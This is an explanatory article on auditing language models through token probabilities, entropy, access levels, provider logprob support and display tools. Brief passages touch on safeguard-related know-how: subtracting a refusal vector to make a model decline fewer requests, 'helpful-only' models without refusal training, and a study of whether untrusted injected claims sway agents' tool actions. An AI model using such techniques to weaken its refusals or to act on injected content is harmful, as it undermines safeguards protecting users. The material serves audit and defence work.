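# Tools for inspecting token-level confidence and internals in language model auditing

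## What a language model computes at each token, and what an auditor can see

A language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are words, parts of words or symbols. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating this step, often thousands of times for a long answer.

To produce each token, a language model computes a long series of intermediate numbers and then a probability for every possible next token. Most users see only the finished text, but researchers have built tools that show these numbers and probabilities. Some tools colour each token by its probability or list the alternatives. Others translate the intermediate numbers into words, labelled features or scores. Auditors use these tools to find parts of an answer that may be unreliable, or to look for behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

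### Who audits a model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The paper distinguishes evaluation, which measures a model's properties, from verification, which confirms one specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. An audit may include both. Tools that display probabilities and internals mostly help with evaluation.

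The person using these tools may work for the developer, on a team that tests models before release. That team has the deepest access and knows how colleagues trained the model, but its employer wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for third parties.

An outside evaluator, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the research organisation METR, doesn't face that pressure but usually has too little access and time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

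A compliance officer often works for an organisation that uses a model and has to certify that the use is lawful and safe, frequently without being able to program. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, built a browser-based evaluation tool for compliance officers, technical experts and specialists in the field of use. They observe that raw log-probabilities in a terminal window may be clear to an engineer but opaque to the officer who must certify that a model does not invent medical claims. The EU AI Act's human-oversight duty requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers interpret the output correctly (European Commission, *Article 14*). According to a law firm's summary (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), the duty starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration,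 and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

### From a prompt to an activation

A program called a tokenizer cuts the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is" into five tokens, in this case one per word. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and from then on works only with lists of numbers. The list it holds at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

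Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two modules in each. The attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, which is why the activation at "is" can contain information about Australia. The second module, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, connects the MLP with the recall of facts.

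Neither module overwrites the activation. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. If h is the activation that enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. (The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Unrolled over all layers, the activation at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything that the modules have added so far.

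Activations in real models have thousands of numbers. A toy model with two layers and only two numbers per activation is enough to follow the sums. Its values, all invented, run as follows at the position of "is":

| Step | Adds | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | – | (1, −1) |
| Layer 1, attention | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Layer 1, MLP | (0, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) |
| Layer 2, attention | (0.5, 0) | (2, 0) |
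| Layer 2, MLP | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |

### From an activation to a token

A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last activation into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The toy model has only four tokens, while real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands. Each token has its own row in the matrix: "Canberra" (1, 2), "Sydney" (1, 1), "Melbourne" (0, 1) and "a" (1, −2). To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in its row by the matching number in the activation and adds the results. For "Canberra" that gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. The other logits are 3, 1 and 0.

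Because the residual stream is a sum, an auditor can split a logit into the contributions of individual modules. Just before the last MLP, the activation (2, 0) would have given "Canberra", "Sydney" and "a" the same score of 2. The MLP's output adds 2 to "Canberra" and 1 to "Sydney", and subtracts 2 from "a". In a real transformer the split is less straightforward, since layer normalisation rescales the activation by an amount that depends on the input.

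The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses, the formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1, the four exponentials are 54.60, 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 78.40. "Canberra" therefore has a probability of 54.60 / 78.40, or 0.696.

Tools often report the log-probability, or logprob, which is the natural logarithm of a token's probability, log pᵢ. For "Canberra" it is −0.36, and for the other tokens −1.36, −3.36 and −4.36. A logprob is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the token. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the probability of a long text, which is a product of many small numbers, into a sum.

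Entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the whole vocabulary:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is in bits because the logarithm is base 2. At T = 1 the four tokens contribute 0.36, 0.50, 0.17 and 0.08 bits, so the entropy is 1.12 bits after rounding. It would be 0 if one token held all the probability and 2 if all four were equally likely.

| | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
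|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Canberra" | 4 | 0.879 | 0.696 | 0.509 |
| Probability of "Sydney" | 3 | 0.119 | 0.256 | 0.309 |
| Probability of "Melbourne" | 1 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.114 |
| Probability of "a" | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.013 | 0.069 |
| Log-probability of "Canberra" | | −0.13 | −0.36 | −0.68 |
| Entropy in bits | | 0.55 | 1.12 | 1.64 |

The logits are the same in every column. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it, so the same model with the same prompt can give "Canberra" a probability of 88 or 51 per cent. An auditor who does not know the temperature used to compute a displayed probability cannot compare it with one from another tool.

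A log-probability describes one token, whereas entropy describes the whole next-token distribution at a position. "Sydney" has a log-probability of −1.36 and "Canberra" has −0.36, but the entropy is 1.12 bits whichever one the model writes. Both count as token confidence, a general term for any score that a tool computes from the next-token distribution. Neither measures whether an answer is true. Calibration is the separate question of whether answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70 per cent of the time.

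In the last step, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities. At T = 1, the toy model writes "Canberra" in about 70% of runs and "Sydney" in about 25%. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation with six tokens instead of five.

Every later probability is therefore conditional on what the model has already written, including its mistakes. Suppose the model writes "Sydney" and then nine tokens that each have a probability of 0.95 because they are likely continuations of the false statement. Lucas and colleagues give the mean log-probability over all tokens as a way to summarise confidence in a whole sequence, and here it is −0.18. A correct two-token answer, "Canberra" and then a full stop with a probability of 0.9, has a lower mean of −0.23. The wrong answer scores higher because its nine likely tokens offset the low probability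 of "Sydney" in the average.

### Changing an activation to test it

Reading an activation shows what information it contains, but not whether the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues treat most purely observational methods as correlational and look to interventions for causal evidence.

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. If a vector corresponds to refusal, adding it should make the model decline more requests, and subtracting it should make it decline fewer.

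Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of the model with the activation from another run, then continues the computation. For example, an auditor can run the model on "The capital of Australia is" and patch in an activation from "The capital of Austria is". If this moves the answer from "Canberra" towards "Vienna", that activation carries information the answer depends on.

### What each level of access permits

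The access a developer gives determines how many of these numbers an auditor can read. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses three terms from software testing to describe the levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as sampling probabilities or some activations. White-box access covers weights (the model's learned parameters), activations and gradients (how much a small change in one number would change the output). It also allows the auditor to train the model further.

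Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as black-box material, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues also include training data in white-box access, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), such access typically excludes it. For someone choosing a tool, knowing which numbers are available is more useful than knowing the label.

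| Access | What the auditor can read | Tools it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers, sometimes the written reasoning | Repeated sampling; changing words in the prompt and comparing answers; asking the model to explain itself |
| Text with some logprobs | Also the probability of each token and of a few alternatives | Colouring by probability; lists of alternatives; rough entropy |
| Open weights | Every logit, activation and gradient of a published model | Exact entropy; gradient-based attribution; lenses, probes, features and activation verbalizers; steering and patching |
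| Developer's full access | The same for closed and unreleased models, plus training data and earlier versions | All of these; comparison across training; tracing behaviour to training data |

**Text only.** *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. The minimum may still not be enough. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off). Among explanation tools, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, describe perturbation methods, which alter tokens in the prompt and record how the output changes.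 The simplest of these need only text.

An auditor with text alone could run the Australian prompt 100 times at T = 1 and count how often each token appears. The estimate for "Sydney" would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the token "a", which has a probability of 0.013, would never appear in 28 per cent of such batches. With log-probabilities, a single query gives the exact probability of every token that the service includes, though commercial services usually include only a few. Charnock and colleagues list this direct view of the distribution as a benefit of grey-box access. They also note a risk to developers, since outsiders can analyse returned log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

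**Open weights.** When a developer publishes a model's weights, an auditor can run the model on local hardware and record everything in the worked example above, at every layer and position. The auditor can then use tools that need activations. A lens turns a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of tokens. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether an answer is false, from activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, which are directions that researchers then label. An activation verbalizer is a language model that writes a description of an activation. Access to the weights does not include access to the training data or to unreleased versions of the model.

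A developer's pre-release team has full access to the model and can apply the same tools before anyone outside has seen it. The team can also compare checkpoints (copies saved during training), test a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and examine the separate classifiers that filter inputs and outputs. With the training data, it can try to trace a behaviour to the examples behind it, though according to Lee and colleagues, the secrecy of that data hinders this research.

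Outsiders could get close to this without receiving a copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* proposes "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any process on the model indirectly, without direct access to its parameters. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could provide such access through a controlled interface or on their own premises. This kind of access remains uncommon, and most third-party evaluations still have only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues. An outside evaluator of a closed model can therefore seldom use tools that read activations.

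## How token probabilities are obtained

With an open-weight model, an auditor can supply a text and compute the probability the model assigns to each token in it. With a closed model, the auditor can send a prompt to a commercial service and request log-probabilities, but the service returns them only for the tokens the model generates.

### Scoring a fixed text

A transformer that reads a text computes a next-token distribution at every position in it. To score the text, the software looks up the probability each distribution gave to the token that actually follows, without generating anything. In the toy model above, the last token of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has a log-probability of −1.36, although the model would write "Canberra" more often. The log-probabilities of successive tokens add up to that of the whole passage, so an auditor can compare the scores of a true statement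 and a false one, or check whether a model assigns a suspiciously high probability to a confidential document.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, scored fixed texts to test whether untrusted material sways agents, which are language models that choose and call software tools. They fixed a target such as "recipient = alice@company.com". For each target token they took its probability qₜ, given the prompt and the earlier target tokens, and added up the log-odds:

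v = Σₜ [log qₜ − log(1 − qₜ)]

Adding a competing claim to the prompt lowered the target's score by an average of 1.098 when the claim was labeled "untrusted" and 2.079 when it was labeled "trusted". The score can change even when the model's output doesn't, so Liao and colleagues also let the models generate complete actions. Switching the label changed the action in only 5.4% of cases.

These tests used open-weight models. OpenAI's closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, required a rougher substitute that made the model choose between options.

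### Asking a service for logprobs

A commercial service provides access to a model through an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. For each generated token, OpenAI's API can return the token, its bytes, its log probability (logprob) and a list of the most probable alternatives.

Suppose the toy model ran behind such a service and output "Canberra". The auditor would see "Canberra" with a logprob of −0.36 and "Sydney" among the alternatives with −1.36. But the model never continued from "Sydney", so the service has no probabilities for the tokens that would have followed and can't supply the probability of a longer false answer such as "Sydney, the largest city". Putting that answer in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the returned logprobs are for output tokens, as in Google Cloud's API reference.

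The remaining option is to query the model repeatedly and count how often it gives the answer. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) needed the probability that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT would pick a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They computed the probability of the answer's token directly on open models that stood in for the assistants, but for the assistants themselves they estimated it from repeated queries and used a cautious lower bound.

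### Which providers return logprobs

Several of OpenAI's recent models return logprobs only when they don't reason first. Reasoning models write intermediate text, which services usually hide, before they answer. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this text they write. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users obtained logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with the effort set to "none", and from GPT-5.3-codex without stating the effort. GPT-5.4 returned up to 20 alternatives per token. The original GPT-5 models rejected requests for logprobs with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

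According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept the reasoning effort "none", whereas GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do. If logprobs still require that setting, OpenAI's flagship does not return them. This is an inference, and an auditor should test it with a request. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

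Google announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but has since withdrawn them from its newest models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why these models returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that Google no longer returns logprobs for "3.X models" and that this is intended. Availability also depends on the API. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another user reports that Google's newer Interactions API lacks the logprob settings of the older one.

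Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's API. *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to doing so, lists the logprobs field as ignored.

The best figures for other providers come from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), which tested every endpoint (one model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs.

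| Provider and model | Logprobs | Alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Yes, with reasoning off | Up to 20 on GPT-5.4 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.3-codex | Yes, reasoning setting not stated | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Possibly, with reasoning off | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Probably not | – |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Chosen by the user |
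| Google: Gemini 3.x | No | – |
| Anthropic: Claude | No, the field has no effect | – |
| xAI (2025) | Yes | 8 |
| Azure and Fireworks AI (2025) | On some endpoints | 5 |
| DeepSeek and other providers with logprobs on OpenRouter (2025) | On some endpoints | 20 |

Some OpenAI models return logprobs only with reasoning off, so an auditor cannot get probabilities for their hidden reasoning tokens. An auditor who turns reasoning off may be measuring a different configuration from the one people use. Even if these models returned logprobs for the final answer with reasoning on, those logprobs would be conditional on text the auditor cannot see. If a page of hidden reasoning settles on "Canberra", the answer token can have a probability close to 1 even if earlier parts of the reasoning expressed doubt.

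Some checks require access to token probabilities. In *Echoes within the Reasoning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a watermark that lets a developer test whether someone else's service runs a stolen copy of its model. The test uses the service's top logprobs, and Lu and colleagues consider it infeasible if the service returns only text.

### What a list of 20 alternatives leaves out

A list of 20 alternatives omits nearly all of a model's vocabulary. How much this matters depends on the measure the auditor computes.

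Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, asked open models whether an answer was correct and computed a score from the probabilities of the verdict tokens:

p(YES) = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)]

They then discarded everything outside the 20 most probable tokens, as a commercial service would, and computed the score again. They compared the two versions by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The largest difference in AUROC across six combinations of model and dataset was 0.000092. At most 7 of 4,883 answers had neither verdict in the top 20, and those received a neutral score of 0.5.

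Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, found the opposite with a measure of whether a model is moving towards refusing or complying. At each step, the measure compares the logits of about 50 tokens typical of compliance with those of about 50 typical of refusal. When they simulated a top-20 limit on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, only 2–3% of the refusal tokens and 1.5–2.6% of the compliance tokens remained visible, which is roughly one token from each list on average. The truncated measure had almost no correlation with the full one, and even a limit of 200 tokens was not enough to restore the correlation.

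For a yes/no question, the model puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens at one position, and a service returns those tokens. The word lists require probabilities for many tokens that are unlikely at most positions. Before using a service, an auditor can test the planned measure on an open model with and without the limit on returned tokens, as both teams did.

Entropy falls between these cases. If a service returned only the top two tokens of the toy model, the auditor would see probabilities of 0.696 and 0.256 and know that 0.047 was missing. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives an entropy of 0.84 bits, below the true value of 1.12. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy could be anywhere from 1.08 bits, if the missing 0.047 all belonged to one token, to 1.86 bits, if it were spread evenly over the rest. An auditor who reports entropy from a truncated list should give such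 a range or call the figure an approximation.

### Why identical requests return different logprobs

Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and found that each token's logprob fluctuated around an average. Sampling at a temperature above zero makes the generated text vary from run to run, but it does not explain why the first token's logprobs vary, because the model computes them before the software samples a token.

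Identical requests can return different token probabilities. One cause is that a service processes requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and then 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A second cause is that successive requests may go to different processors running different software.

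These differences are usually small, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model writes and therefore the text that follows. Gulati and Wunder found that only about 47% of outputs were byte-identical across runs, even though the model always wrote its most probable token. Setting the temperature to zero therefore does not make a run repeatable. The logprobs a service returns can also vary between runs, so an auditor needs several measurements of a logprob to estimate its spread.

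### Detecting silent changes to a model

An audit applies to the model the provider was serving at the time. Providers may later retrain the model, compress it to save money or change its hidden instructions without telling anyone. Chauvin and colleagues devised logprob tracking, a test for such changes that allows for normal fluctuation in the logprobs.

The auditor sends "x" to the service N times, asks each time for one token of output with its alternatives, and repeats this at a later date. If a token is missing from one response's list, the test gives it the lowest logprob in that response. It then averages each token's logprob within each period and takes the mean absolute difference between the periods:

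S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are token i's averages in the first and second periods. If the average for "Canberra" moved from −0.36 to −0.40 and the average for "Sydney" from −1.36 to −1.28, S would be (0.04 + 0.08) / 2, or 0.06.

To check whether 0.06 is more than noise, the test pools all 2N responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recomputes S. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the observed one. A small p-value means that random splits rarely produce a difference this large, so the service has probably changed between the dates.

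Chauvin and colleagues evaluated the test on five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 altered versions of each model by training it further, deleting weights or adding random noise to the weights. They also mixed the test prompts with other users' prompts to reproduce the noise of a real service. Each comparison used 10 responses per side.

| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year of hourly tests |
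|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of generated texts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

AUROC here is the chance that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so logprob tracking's overall lead over the algebra questions is uncertain. The difference in cost is clear, and logprob tracking was also better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and the text comparison one in two. All three methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that adjusts the model through a small add-on.

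The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities shifted by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the monitoring would have missed many of the subtle changes that the laboratory test could detect. It still flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of these changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints triggered a flag.

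No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one flagged case, the token texts changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer. Chauvin and colleagues therefore propose the test as a cheap first check, followed by a fuller investigation when it flags a change.

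A provider can obstruct one-token tests, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which made these tests impossible on that route.

### Before or after temperature and filtering

Chauvin and colleagues define logprobs as the logarithms of the probabilities at temperature T = 1, before any sampling settings apply. Software can also report probabilities after it has applied the temperature and removed unlikely tokens. A common filter, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

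The toy model shows how far apart the figures can be with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.85:

| | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Logprob of "Canberra" | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either setting (T = 1) | 0.696 | 0.256 | −0.36 | 1.12 |
| After temperature | 0.879 | 0.119 | −0.13 | 0.55 |
| After temperature and top-p | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Canberra" alone reaches 0.85 after the temperature adjustment, so the filter removes everything else. The last row would make the model look completely certain, though it gave "Sydney" about a one in four chance. The order of the steps also matters. If the software filtered first, both "Canberra" and "Sydney" would remain, and "Canberra" would have a final probability of 0.881.

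Token log probabilities (logprobs) computed before sampling settings are applied describe the model, while those computed afterward describe the text that users are likely to get. An auditor can tell which kind a service reports by sending the same prompt several times at each of two temperatures. If the average logprobs change with the temperature, the service reports them after applying it.

Estimating token probabilities by counting sampled answers always measures the distribution after filtering. According to Anthropic, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any top-p other than the default of 0.99 and any temperature below 1. An auditor who samples from these models may never see tokens in the least likely 1% of the distribution, no matter how many times they run the query.

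### What to record

Another auditor can compare or repeat a measurement only with the following details.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, interface, date and time | Logprob support differs between interfaces, and the model behind a name can change |
| Full input, including hidden instructions and the markers that separate turns in a chat | Every probability is conditional on all of it |
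| Whether the text was fixed or generated | A model's own output tends to contain tokens it finds probable |
| Reasoning effort, set explicitly | A user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* reports that the default keeps changing between GPT-5 models |
| Temperature, top-p and any other filter, and whether the probabilities come before or after them | The same token can have a logprob of −0.36 or 0 |
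| Number of alternatives requested and returned | In the GPT-5.2 forum thread, some requests succeeded but returned no logprobs |
| Value given to tokens missing from the list | Chauvin and colleagues use the lowest visible logprob, while Gulati and Wunder use a neutral score |
| Number of repeated requests and the spread of the results | Identical requests return different numbers |
| For a local model: tokenizer, numerical precision, software versions, hardware and batch size | Each can change the logprobs |

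## How tools display token confidence

A 400-token answer with 20 alternatives at each position has 8,000 logprobs. Display tools condense these into a readable form, usually by colouring the text. The choice of what to colour and the thresholds between colours can make the same answer look safe or doubtful.

### Coloured text

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is an early display of this kind, built to help people spot machine-written text. It is based on the assumption that text generators mostly pick high-probability words, while people often choose words with low probability under a model. GLTR runs any text through a small language model such as GPT-2 and ranks the vocabulary at each position by probability. It shows words ranked in the top 10 in green, the top 100 in yellow, the top 1,000 in red and the rest in purple, and the user can change these limits. The colors show only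 how highly the model ranks each word, whoever wrote the text.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested the colours on 150 generated and 150 human-written articles. The share of words in each colour band separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.87. The average probability had an AUROC of 0.71, which varied widely between sources. In a separate study, 35 students identified generated text more often with the colours than without them.

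Later tools colour tokens by probability, often as computed by the model that wrote the answer. In *Llama-Annotate*, Schultheis and John (2024) present a viewer for token confidences and alternatives, meant to help people build intuition for how a model works. They also suggest using it for context-aware spellchecking and for seeing how a different prompt or model changes the reading of a text. Their abstract doesn't mention a user test.

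LLM-FACETS, a browser-based tool for people who may not program, colours tokens by probability in five tiers: dark green for 0.8 and above, light green from 0.6, yellow from 0.4, orange from 0.2 and red below 0.2. Lucas and colleagues designed the colours for non-technical auditors, but they recommend the display mainly to technical experts and direct compliance officers to other measures. They have not yet run a formal user study.

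*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a tool for humanities scholars who want to read two models' answers closely. The tool leaves tokens above roughly 70% probability uncoloured and shades the rest from pale yellow to deep red. The paper demonstrates it on a single prompt about an essay by Italo Calvino. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) describes a viewer for researchers and programmers who study generated code. The viewer's text colour changes from black to dark yellow, orange and then red as a token's probability falls. The paper includes a walkthrough but no user test.

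Rank and probability can give opposite impressions of the same token. The table below applies the default rules of GLTR and LLM-FACETS to three tokens from the toy model and two from Berry's demonstration.

| Token | Probability | Rank | Probability relative to the top token | GLTR's rule | LLM-FACETS' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (toy model) | 0.696 | 1 | 1.00 | Green | Light green |
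| "and" (GPT-4o) | 0.493 | 1 | 1.00 | Green | Yellow |
| "Sydney" (toy model) | 0.256 | 2 | 0.37 | Green | Orange |
| "concerning" (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.118 | 4 | 0.78 | Green | Red |
| "a" (toy model) | 0.013 | 4 | 0.02 | Green | Red |

GLTR colors all five tokens green because they rank in the top 10. That suits the detection of generated text, but an auditor looking for weak points in a model's own answer would see little except green. LLM-FACETS colors "concerning" and "a" the same red, although "concerning" was nearly as probable as the top choice and "a" was about 50 times less probable than "Canberra". GLTR's second overlay distinguishes these two tokens because it shows each token's probability relative to the top choice.

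### Lists of alternatives

Most of these tools open a list of alternatives when the user points at or clicks on a token. In the Calvino example, Gemini wrote of "the intersection of humanity and technology, particularly concerning themes" that bear on AI. The list for "concerning" contains "the" (15.1%), "through" (13.9%), "in" (12.8%), and "concerning" and "themes" (11.8% each). Berry observes that "through" would have kept roughly the same meaning, while "in" would have shifted the register and "the" would have led to a different sentence structure. Berry concludes that another choice here would have changed the shape of the argument as well as the phrasing. The example does not show whether low confidence also points to errors.

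A low probability can simply mean that many continuations are acceptable. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked Llama 2 to name a president, and its first choice, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377 because the model knows many presidents. They propose marking each word with two numbers instead of one. The first rises as the model's preference spreads over several tokens. The second, computed from the K highest logits z₁ to z_K, rises when all of those logits are low:

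EU = K / Σₖ (zₖ + 1)

For the toy model's four logits, EU is 4 / (5 + 4 + 2 + 1), or 0.33. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged but lower EU to 0.08. Ma and colleagues interpret a low EU with spread-out probabilities as a sign that the model has learned several suitable tokens. An auditor needs the raw logits to compute EU, because logprobs don't preserve the logits' overall level.

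A list of alternatives covers only the next token. In TokenScope, the user can replace a token with an alternative or with custom text, and the model continues from there. Esmaeili's example replaces "return" with "print" in a sorting function and keeps both versions as branches of a tree. *Revealing the Unwritten* (2025) also uses a tree, which displays the runner-up texts and their probabilities from beam search, a method that extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable.

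### Entropy along the text

LLMbench and TokenScope also plot entropy as a curve across the answer, so a reader can find passages where the model had many plausible next tokens, regardless of which one it sampled. LLMbench can show the same data as a grid with one cell per token or as a three-dimensional landscape.

Entropy and token probability can draw a reader's attention to different words. In another of Berry's runs, Gemini wrote "intersects" with a probability of 1.6%, and LLMbench reported an entropy of 1.644 bits. The word "concerning" had a higher probability, 11.8%, but also a higher reported entropy, 2.315 bits. A reader would therefore notice "concerning" first on the entropy curve, but "intersects" first when using the probability colours.

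LLMbench's entropy figures also have a ceiling. The 2.315 bits at "concerning" match the entropy of the five listed candidates after their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Five tokens can never give more than log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, however uncertain the model is. These five cover only 65% of the probability. No missing token can be more probable than the fifth candidate, so the full entropy must be at least 2.99 bits. At GPT-4o's "and", the listed candidates cover 99.7% of the probability, so the reported 1.567 bits are nearly right. The display therefore understates the difference in entropy between the two models at these positions.

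### One word, several tokens

Models assign probabilities to tokens rather than to the words people read. Suppose a model writes "Queanbeyan", a town near Canberra, as three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.98. A tool that colours whole words has to combine these three numbers, and the word's colour depends on the method it uses.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Colour with LLM-FACETS' tiers | Coloured with a 70% cut-off? |
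|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 | 0.44 | Yellow | Yes |
| Minimum | Lowest of the three | 0.5 | Yellow | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of the product | 0.76 | Light green | No |
| Arithmetic mean | Sum divided by 3 | 0.79 | Light green | No |

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes these three tokens at this point. It falls as words get longer, so six tokens at 0.9 each give 0.53 even though none of them is doubtful. The geometric mean corrects for length, but it can hide a weak first token. Once the model has written the start of "Queanbeyan", the spelling largely determines the rest, so the later tokens get high probabilities even if the model has picked the wrong town. The minimum shows the weakest token's probability, but it gives the same score to a word with one token at 0.5 and a word with three tokens at 0.5.

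The product or the minimum is safer for an auditor checking names, dates or doses. Colouring each token separately avoids the problem, but a single word can then have several colours. "Queanbeyan", for example, would have one yellow piece followed by two dark green ones.

TokenScope averages token scores over larger units of code, such as expressions, statements and lines. If a token overlaps two units, the tool assigns it to the one with higher priority, for example a variable name over a bracket. Averages over a line have the same weakness as the mean over a word, since many predictable brackets and keywords can outweigh one low-confidence name.

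### Thresholds and punctuation

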